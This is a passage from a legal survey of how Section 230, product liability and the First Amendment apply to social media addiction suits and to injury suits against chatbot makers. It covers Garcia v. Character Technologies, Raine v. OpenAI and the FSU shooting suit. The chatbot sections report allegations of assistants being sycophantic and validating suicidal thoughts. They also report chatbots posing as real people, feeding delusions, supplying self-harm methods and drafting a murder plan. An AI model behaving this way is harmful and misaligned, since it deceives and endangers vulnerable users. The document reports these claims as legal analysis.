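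The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim. The parents sued Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without changing or deleting anything a user sent. Snap had also made the filter and the reward system itself, so the dangerous features did not come from a third party. But the court said the parents could not blame Snap for pictures in which other users showed off their speed, even if those pictures had encouraged the young men. Later plaintiffs have tended to overlook this limit.

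The same court distinguished *Lemmon* in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). The plaintiff was a 15-year-old boy in Nova Scotia who had told the app he was an adult. Over four days in 2019, it matched him with four men, each of whom raped him. He argued that an app that matches children with predators is defective. The court held that Section 230 barred his design, negligence and failure-to-warn claims, because a duty to keep adults and children apart would have required Grindr to monitor users' information and suppress some of their communications. It also refused to treat Grindr's statement about a "safe and secure environment" as a promise like the one Yahoo made to Barnes.

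Snap could fix the defect alleged in *Lemmon* by removing a speedometer, whereas both Grindr plaintiffs wanted the company to identify a lying user and cut that user off from others. The boy's case is the harder of the two to decide, because Grindr could have asked for proof of age when he signed up, without reading anyone's messages. But the check would have prevented his injury only by stopping particular people from communicating. A claim that a platform should have checked a child's age so that it could alert the parents is closer to *Lemmon*.

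### The federal addiction cases, feature by feature

The features at issue in suits accusing social media companies of addicting children are harder to classify than a speedometer. Since 2022, families, school districts and nearly every state have sued Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok or Snap. The federal courts sent their cases to one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports that she had about 2,400 cases by August 2026 and that the California state courts had about 3,300 more.

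In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the companies' motion to dismiss the young users' main claims. Both sides had invited her to treat each platform as a whole, but she went through the alleged defects one at a time, asking whether a company could fix each one without changing which third-party content it published, when, or how much.

| Alleged defect | Did Section 230 bar the claim? | Main reason |
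|---|---|---|
| A feed with no end | Yes | An end point would limit how much users' material the platform shows |
| No default limits on session length, or blocks at night and in school hours | Yes | Same reason |
| Algorithms that maximise time on the app | Yes | Choosing and ranking posts is publishing |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Yes | The accounts are users' information |
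| Short or vanishing posts | Yes | The form and lifetime of a post are a publisher's choices |
| Timing of notifications about users' posts | Yes | The notifications publish users' material |
| Timing of notifications about the platform's own content | No, but the First Amendment did | The material is the platform's own speech |
| Weak age checks and parental controls | No | The platform can improve them without altering posts |
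| No tools for users to limit their own time | No | The user, not the platform, would decide when to stop |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | No | Closing an account is not a decision about what to publish |
| Poor tools for reporting predators | No | A better form does not dictate what the platform does with a report |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | No | The platform made the filter, as in *Lemmon* |

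The list is more favourable to the companies than press coverage of the litigation suggests. Most of the features people have in mind when they call an app addictive are in the half that Section 230 protects. The claims that survive mainly concern controls that a platform failed to offer.

The judge's distinction is weak in places. Under her ruling, a platform may be defective if it offers no time limit for users to switch on, but Section 230 protects it if it fails to switch the same limit on by default. Her reason was that a default limit reduces what the platform shows to people who never asked for less. Yet a company can impose a limit without looking at any posts, so the claim would not obviously fail under *Calise*, where the Ninth Circuit asked whether a duty would force a company to monitor third-party content. Colorado's solicitor general, Shannon Stevenson, made that argument for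 the states in January 2026. The Next Web quoted her as saying that the companies "can remedy" the features "without looking at any third party content at all".

Gonzalez Rogers took the same approach to the claims by states and school districts in 2024. She let most of them go forward, while finding that Section 230 imposed "a fairly significant limitation", as the Ninth Circuit later summarised her rulings. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned users about the risk of addiction. A jury can therefore hear about endless feeds even though it may not find the feed itself defective. The failure-to-warn claim was one of the issues the companies tried to raise in the appeal that failed in August 2026.

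She ruled much the same way after discovery. In February 2026 she denied the companies summary judgment on a Kentucky school district's claims and again rejected their Section 230 defence, according to Goldman's *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog). In June she sent the states' case against Meta to trial. She found real factual disputes over whether Meta had deceived the public, whether its design was harmful and what it knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

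### A claim that is indifferent to the posts

Massachusetts sued Meta separately in state court, alleging that it had designed Instagram to induce compulsive use by children and had lied about the app's safety and how well it kept out underage users. On 10 April 2026, in *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms*, the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, unanimously held that Section 230 barred none of these claims.

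The court took its test from *Henderson*, the Fourth Circuit's decision about background reports. A claim treats a company as a publisher only if it is based on both the company's spreading of third-party information and the content of that information. The judges accepted that infinite scroll, autoplay videos and disappearing posts are publishing tools, so they rejected the state's comparison with *Lemmon*, where the claims had not concerned publishing at all. But the state alleged that the features themselves keep children on the app, whatever the posts are about. "In this sense, the claim is indifferent as to the content published," the court wrote. Meta argued that the features could not addict anyone without posts to show, but the judges replied that needing some content to function was not enough to meet the test.

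Under this test, nearly every feature that Gonzalez Rogers listed as protected loses its protection if the plaintiff complains about the time a child spent on the platform and not about what the child saw. The Massachusetts court said it was not persuaded by her reasoning.

Goldman criticized the decision in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026). His main objection is that choosing material and presenting it are parts of the same editorial decision. When a newspaper decides to run a story, it also decides whether to put it on the front page, how large to make the headline and whether to continue the text on an inside page. He considers Meta's choice of when to deliver a post as much a part of publishing it as the choice to carry it.

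Goldman is right about how editors work, and the court largely agreed with him, since it called the features publishing tools. They disagree about what follows from that. If a newspaper printed its stories in ink that made readers ill, the ink would be part of presenting the news, but a sick reader's complaint would not be about any story. Goldman could fairly reply that the order and length of a feed are editorial choices, unlike ink. The disagreement then comes down to whether a court prefers the broad protection for editorial functions in *Zeran* or the narrower test in *Henderson*.

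Goldman also predicts that plaintiffs will now say they are suing over the design choices that promoted a harmful post, not over the post itself. The court's reasoning does not go that far. Lawyers for the victim who mixed two cleaners could argue that an endless feed led to the fatal tip, but the tip's content caused the injury. Such a claim depends on content, so it should fail in Massachusetts as well. Goldman's criticism of how the court handled the deception claims is stronger. Some courts, including the Ninth Circuit in *Doe v. Grindr*, have applied Section 230 when a company's claim to be safe is really about its moderation, and the Massachusetts judges did not discuss those cases. They could have distinguished them, because Massachusetts alleges that Meta made claims about its own product, calling Instagram safe and not addictive despite internal reports suggesting otherwise.

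### The verdicts of March 2026

A New Mexico jury reached a verdict against Meta on 24 March, and a Los Angeles jury did the same the next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

The Los Angeles plaintiff, then 20, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Hers was the first of the grouped California state court cases to reach a verdict. The judge had told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos she saw. After 43 hours of deliberation, they found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and Google for 30 percent. For companies this large, the award matters mainly as an indication of what the thousands of other cases might be worth.

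New Mexico, by contrast, argued that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of children. The jury agreed and set damages at $375 million. On 7 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a youth mental health fund, with $420 million for treatment and $147 million for awareness and prevention, bringing the total to about $942 million. A verdict based on a company's own misleading statements is more likely to survive a Section 230 challenge than one based on design. Some of the state's theories were weaker. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, which largely welcomed the verdicts, objected to the state's argument that Meta had endangered children by encrypting private messages.

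Both companies deny the claims and said they would appeal. Meta first asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

Masnick, quoted in Platformer, makes the same point by imagining an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same endless scroll, autoplay and notifications, but nobody would be addicted to it. He concludes that the features are harmless without the posts, so a suit over the features is really a suit over the posts.

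Platformer reverses the thought experiment, imagining a platform that leaves the worst posts unchanged but makes users tap a button to see each new one, sends no notifications and doesn't autoplay videos. It argues that fewer people would be harmed, because a little friction makes it easier to look away. On this account, the posts are harmful, and the design determines how much of them people see.

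Both experiments can be right, because an injury can have more than one cause, as Judge Bloom accepted in the Tesla case. Masnick's version shows that there would be no addiction without the posts, but the Ninth Circuit in *Internet Brands* and the Massachusetts court both refused to treat a but-for connection as enough for Section 230 to bar a claim. His argument is stronger when applied to proof of harm. A state can show that autoplay increases the time a child spends on an app without discussing any particular video. But a young woman who says that Instagram damaged her mental health has to explain how, and if her explanation includes pictures of thin bodies or posts about self-harm, part of the injury came from content. Jurors told to ignore the posts have no reliable way to separate out that part. The best evidence would be a test, which only the platforms are in a position to run, that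 turned off one feature for some users without changing the posts they saw.

### The states' trial and the settlement

The case that Gonzalez Rogers had cleared for trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey trying their claims first. Meta told the court that the four states wanted $1.4 trillion in penalties, close to the company's market value. On 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies accept comparable protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

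Meta also agreed to redesign its apps for users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during the school day, by default;
- no display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
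- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 barred the young users' claims corresponding to several of these terms, including the default time limit and the night-time block. The states would have had trouble getting her to order them after a verdict. A settlement could include them because Section 230 is a defence, which a company can give up by agreement, as the *Barnes* court pointed out.

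The same day, Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, a court order that makes the terms enforceable, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Most of the obligations last ten years, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement does not end the suits by individuals and school districts, and it gives private plaintiffs no right to sue if Meta violates the terms. Under its terms, it also sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states, which will make it harder for a family elsewhere to argue that a reasonable company would have had a two-hour limit all along.

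### Meta's petition in the Nevada case

Nineteen days before the settlement, Meta had asked the US Supreme Court to decide the legal question. Nevada had filed three suits in its own courts, over Instagram, Facebook and the messaging service Messenger. In April 2026 the Nevada Supreme Court refused to stop them. It relied on its 2025 ruling, in a similar case against TikTok, that Section 230 does not protect content-neutral design features.

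Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that each feature reflects a decision publishers have always made. Endless scroll and autoplay reflect decisions about how much to publish, 24-hour posts reflect a decision about how long to publish something, and displaying likes is a choice to publish one kind of user content. Notifications tell readers that something is available. Meta argues that a platform cannot avoid these choices, since it has to show either a lot of material or a little.

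The petition also relies on the statute's phrase "publisher or speaker". Meta argues that "speaker" already covers liability for the content, so "publisher" must cover something more, namely decisions about presentation. This is unconvincing because the two words cover different conduct even if both concern content. A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter is liable for publishing the libel, although it did not speak it.

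Meta's better textual argument comes from the definition of an access software provider, which lists tools that "display" and "organize" material. It would be odd for Congress to name these functions and then let people sue companies for performing them. But the definition only identifies who can use the defence, and a company that organises posts can still use that defence when someone sues over what a post says.

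Meta also argued that Congress approved the broad reading in 2018, when it added the sex-trafficking exception but left subsection (c)(1) unchanged after two decades of rulings that followed *Zeran*. The courts in those cases agreed about a publisher's editorial functions but had rarely had to decide whether an autoplay setting was one, so it is hard to say that Congress approved an answer to that question.

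By Meta's count, federal appeals courts and state courts have split eight to four in its favour. Such splits are the usual reason the Supreme Court takes a case, and Meta called Nevada's case an "excellent vehicle" because the lower courts had decided both the Section 230 and the First Amendment issues as pure questions of law. In May, the justices had rejected Meta's appeal in a Vermont addiction suit (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*), but that appeal was about whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction over the company.

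Nevada then joined the August settlement before its response to the petition was due, for $184 million according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada wins $184M in settlement with Meta* (2026). The justices seldom rule on settled disputes, so this petition is unlikely to produce an answer. Meta had also obtained extra time to seek review of the Massachusetts decision, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Massachusetts* (2026), but Massachusetts settled too.

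The families and school districts are still suing. Meta and Google can raise Section 230 in the California courts as they appeal the Los Angeles verdict. The first federal trials of the school districts' claims are due to start in February 2027. After a judgment in one of them, the Ninth Circuit could decide whether Gonzalez Rogers was right about which claims Section 230 bars.

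## Injury claims against the makers of chatbots

A social media company can say that other people wrote the posts in a child's feed, but a chatbot company supplies both the app and the words, so it usually defends an injury suit with ordinary tort law. It may argue that it owed the injured person no duty, that the user misused the product, or that the user's own suicide or crime was the real cause of the harm. Since October 2024, families have sued over suicides, psychotic episodes and killings that they blame on chatbots. No such suit appears to have reached a verdict, so most of the facts are still allegations.

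### How the complaints are built

Lawyers for the parents of a dead teenager concentrate on the app's features rather than the worst things the chatbot told the child, because courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, as in the mushroom guide case. In November 2025 a law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, and an advocacy group, the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the California courts to handle eight suits against OpenAI together. In their petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a Superior Court of California proceeding, they blame ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its imitation of empathy, its habit of agreeing with users (known as sycophancy), its efforts to prolong conversations and its constant availability. Other plaintiffs also blame weak age checks and the lack of a cut-off when a user is in crisis.

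A plaintiff has to explain how each feature caused harm and, under the risk-utility test, what the company could reasonably have done instead.

| Feature | How it allegedly causes harm | A safer design the plaintiff could propose | Can a court judge the feature without judging the chatbot's words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like persona | Users trust or love it as they would a person | Regular reminders that it is software | Partly |
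| Memory of past chats | Users become more dependent on it | Memory off by default for minors | Mostly |
| Agreeableness | It confirms delusions and despair | Training and testing against flattery | No |
| Weak age checks | Children reach material meant for adults | Proof of age | Yes |
| No cut-off in a crisis | The conversation continues after a user mentions suicide | Ending the chat and offering human help | Mostly, since the trigger is what the user writes |

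The plaintiffs' best design claim is probably that the chatbot should have cut off conversations about self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for these conversations. If that is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a cut-off was impractical. The company could still answer that despair is harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics, and that ending a conversation might leave a desperate person more alone.

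Agreeableness is harder to challenge in court, because most users want a pleasant assistant. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they could prove that OpenAI knew its model was too agreeable. According to AI Productivity, they allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

Complaints also include a failure-to-warn claim about risks such as dependence. The plaintiff does not need to propose a better design but must show that someone would have read the warning and acted on it.

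The family must also show that the product caused the injury. Typically, they argue that its features made the user dependent or deluded, that this led to particular conversations, and that those conversations led to the death. The company can dispute any of these steps, for instance by pointing to an illness that began before the user started using the app. Chat logs provide unusually detailed evidence, but the company holds them. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had called his last messages trade secrets, and that her lawyers had reviewed them but she could not (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

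### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which was rated for ages 12 and over, lets users talk to chatbots called Characters, which play fictional people, celebrities and therapists. The Characters stammered, displayed the dots that show someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people.

Sewell mostly talked to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen Character. He gave up basketball, spent more time alone and paid for the premium version of the app. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his problems to social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked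 the Daenerys Character what it would say if he could come home to it right then. It replied "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

His mother made these allegations in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the claims go forward. In doing so, she had to assume that the allegations were true.

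The defendants argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway followed the Florida ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product. Garcia objected to what the Characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave the Characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conversations may have harmed Sewell, she reasoned, but the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

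Against the negligence claim, the defendants cited a Florida rule that a person generally has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide without having taken custody of them, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that they had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway still found a duty under another Florida rule, which applies to anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public, given how much they allegedly knew about its dangers. Her reasoning matters for later cases because chatbot companies don't have custody of their users.

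The defendants also objected that Garcia had not alleged a habit of reading warnings. Conway replied that Garcia did not have to, and accepted her allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks. Garcia would have had to prove that allegation at a trial. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, asks whether a mother who did not use the app would have seen a warning in it.

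Conway also let Garcia pursue claims that Characters had deceptively posed as real people and that the company had violated a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online with children under 16. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother. At that stage, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

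AI Productivity reported that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar suits over harm to teenagers. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can follow the ruling's reasoning but do not have to.

### Google's part in the app

Garcia argued that Google had supplied a defective component. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left that November and about a year later launched Character.AI, which ran on Google's cloud computing. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's model, and it rehired both founders.

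Conway noted that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But she let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that Google employees had invented and first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating it into the app. Google called the companies "entirely separate" and denied designing any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025).

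Goldman worries that anyone who supplies a model for another company's app could now be strictly liable for the app's harms. The ruling is narrower, because the usual limits on a part maker's liability still apply. But a developer that adapts its model for a customer's companion app and runs it on its own servers could face strict liability.

Conway also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted the distribution of a defective product to proceed. That claim requires actual knowledge, and the evidence for it was research by Google employees, who had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. This evidence seems thin, because knowing that a kind of technology can mislead people is different from knowing that a particular app, released after its makers had left Google, is defective. Goldman points out that Google had not had a chance to show what anyone had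 done to fix the problem.

### When one sentence does the harm

Conway's distinction works well for age checks, because a court can decide whether an app should verify a user's age without reading any conversations. It works badly for the victim who asked a chatbot about stained tiles, an adult who used the chatbot once and never became attached to it. The harm came from one sentence recommending that the victim mix two cleaners, and that sentence looks like the sort of information that Judge Sneed refused to treat as a product in the mushroom case.

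The victim's lawyer would instead blame the design, saying that the app lacked a filter for dangerous combinations of chemicals. Conway's reasoning helps the victim, because a filter would have kept the sentence from reaching the user. But every sentence a chatbot writes depends on how its developer designed it. If that were enough to make a claim about design, no claim would fall on the expression side of her line. Goldman calls the line "illusory" for a related reason, that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

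A more defensible claim would define the defect as a measurable rate of failure. In a hypothetical test, a chatbot asked about stained tiles 1,000 times might recommend the poisonous mixture 30 times, while a version with an affordable filter did so once. The claim would then concern how reliably a system performs a task, as with brakes that sometimes fail. A court would have to decide only whether the chemistry was wrong, not whether an idea was worth publishing. The developer could answer that a publisher might also reduce its errors by hiring fact-checkers, and *Winter* imposed no duty to do so. But Putnam had not written the mushroom guide, whereas a developer builds the system that composes the answers.

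This approach suits questions with a right answer. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Testers could measure how often ChatGPT misjudges such symptoms, but not whether its spiritual guidance was sound.

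The approach fails altogether for a complaint about ideas. Mathias Habib's family sued in October 2026 after the 15-year-old killed himself. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), they allege that ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. This comes close to a claim against a book on how to live well, which Sneed feared product liability would allow. The family's better arguments concern his age and the lack of safeguards.

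### Misuse and terms of use in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT told him his suicidal thoughts were valid and later gave him information about methods.

OpenAI denied causing his death. In its November 2025 answer, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

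The weakness of this defence is its claim that the misuse was "unforeseeable". Product makers generally must allow for misuse they can foresee, such as a child climbing on a chair, and foreseeable misuse usually reduces an award without defeating the claim. A policy that forbids using a product for suicide is good evidence that the company foresaw such use. OpenAI would do better to argue that it took reasonable precautions. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). That helps the company on causation, because it suggests that one more warning would have changed nothing, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger, so a jury may ask why the conversations continued.

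OpenAI also cited a contractual limit on its liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). Such a limit is a weak defence against a dead child's family, because minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia did on Sewell's behalf, and the parents never agreed to the terms themselves. However, some states hold a family to terms that the dead person accepted.

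The parents' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the California cases, which by then numbered twelve. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until the courts assigned a judge to oversee them all. His order did not address whether any claim was valid, and no court appears to have ruled on that question by December 2026.

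Five of the eight cases in the original petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four include a claim of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under that doctrine, violating a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. The petition cites California's laws against involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. The assisted-suicide law punishes someone who deliberately helps. This creates the same problem as in libel, because usually nobody at the company has seen the conversation.

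### Suicide and crime as intervening causes

A company can accept that its chatbot contributed to a death and still argue that someone's deliberate act was the legal cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act. They made exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person and, in many states, when the defendant's wrongdoing had produced the state of mind that led to the death. The second exception fits chatbot cases best, which is one reason the complaints describe dependence and delusion at such length. Courts also generally treat a crime by someone else as the legal cause, unless the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless.

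In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, asked ChatGPT when the area near the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role.

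Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously show an intent to kill. That is persuasive for each question on its own, because thousands of students want to know when a building is busy. Joshi's case depends on whether the questions together revealed a plan. A person reading the whole conversation might have noticed one, but OpenAI would need software to do this, and even a low rate of false alarms would send police to many innocent people.

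OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The best-known precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. *Tarasoff* does not bind a court applying Florida law, and it involved a professional treating a patient who had threatened an identifiable woman. OpenAI also argued that the First Amendment protects it, and Joshi replied to that defence in October (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The judge does not appear to have ruled. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of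 FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

The causal argument is stronger when a chatbot allegedly supplied the motive. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The suits allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the bank administering Adams's estate sued in state court, where its suit is now one of the coordinated cases, while Soelberg's estate is part of a federal suit. Adams's estate has the more sympathetic claim because she was not the user and did nothing wrong.

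OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favour of the state cases. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state cases would settle every issue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling decided only where the suit could proceed. A complaint reported in November goes further than either Florida State suit. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). If the chat logs support this allegation, OpenAI could hardly argue that her questions looked innocent.

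### Why Section 230 plays a small part

OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence against the Raines, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework" (Semafor). Semafor wrote that Character.AI had sought dismissal under Section 230, but a lawyer quoted in Fortune said the company had not raised the defence. Conway's 49-page order does not mention the statute.

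Character.AI arguably had the better claim to the defence, because its users can write a name and description for a Character and share it, so other people supply part of what a user sees in the app. But Garcia alleged that even those Characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data. A user's description of a fictional queen also does not contain the replies that the chatbot later generates for a child.

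The companies probably also have tactical reasons for caution. Listing Section 230 in an answer to a complaint takes little effort and keeps the defence available. If a company built a motion to dismiss around it, the court could issue the first ruling that Section 230 does not cover chatbots, which every later plaintiff would cite. Goldman observes that the *Garcia* defendants relied on users' right to receive the chatbots' output, which let them avoid saying who wrote the words and left them free to deny being the publisher in other disputes, such as libel suits.

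### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The eight states cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

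A state that sues over deception avoids many of the difficulties in the families' cases. It does not need to show that ChatGPT is a product, and it can generally seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that they caused a particular death. Section 230 is also unlikely to protect OpenAI, because the statements are its own. But courts often dismiss vague assurances as puffery, and calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable" may be too vague to prove false. The states have a stronger claim over the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which parents use to decide what a child may download. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The pledge was specific, but few parents are likely to have relied on it.

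OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In September a federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had deceived anyone, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The other eight suits are newer, and none appears to have produced a ruling. Nine state courts may now consider similar claims under different consumer-protection laws, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on much the same facts.

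## How far free speech protects words that cause harm

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's entire suit on free-speech grounds. OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence against Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. A company can raise this defence whether or not Section 230 covers it, but the two defences have different legal tests.

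### How the First Amendment differs from Section 230

Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's words, including words that the Constitution does not protect. If a member of a forum posts a libel, the forum is protected, but the member can still be liable. The First Amendment protects a company's own words, with exceptions for content such as obscenity, fraud, defamation and incitement. Several of these exceptions depend on the speaker's state of mind, as libel does under *Sullivan* and *Gertz*.

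Outside the exceptions, courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a rule that burdens speech because of what the speech says. Such a rule survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If a rule burdens speech only as a side effect, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. The choice between the two often decides the case, according to *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026) by Becca Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

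A judge can often apply Section 230 from the complaint alone, but a free-speech defence may require evidence of what the company knew, what it intended and how its product came to produce the words. In suits over books, the judge can read the book, and courts have often dismissed such suits at the start. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) finds a "mountain of case-law precedent" for doing so, which Character Technologies relied on in its motion to dismiss. With a chatbot, a judge has less information at that stage, because the answers are in private logs and how far anyone chose them is a technical question.

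### Books, films and games blamed for injuries

Courts have usually rejected suits that blame a book, film or game for what someone did after reading, watching or playing it. In the Fifth Circuit's *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc* (1987), a 14-year-old boy, Troy D., died trying a dangerous sexual practice he had read about in the pornographic magazine *Hustler*. The article described the pleasure the practice could give, but warned at least ten times that it could kill. Troy's mother, Diane Herceg, and the friend who found his body sued. The trial judge dismissed their claims for negligence and product liability and let a jury decide only whether the article had incited Troy. The jury awarded them $182,000.

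The appeals court threw out the verdict. Judge Alvin Rubin held that no fair reading of the article could make it advocate the practice, let alone incite anyone to try it. He explained that negligence was not enough to remove the article's protection, because a magazine could then be liable for contributing to an injury by writing about crack or hang-gliding. He also rejected the plaintiffs' proposal to protect non-political speech less, because judges would end up judging speech by what the majority considered proper.

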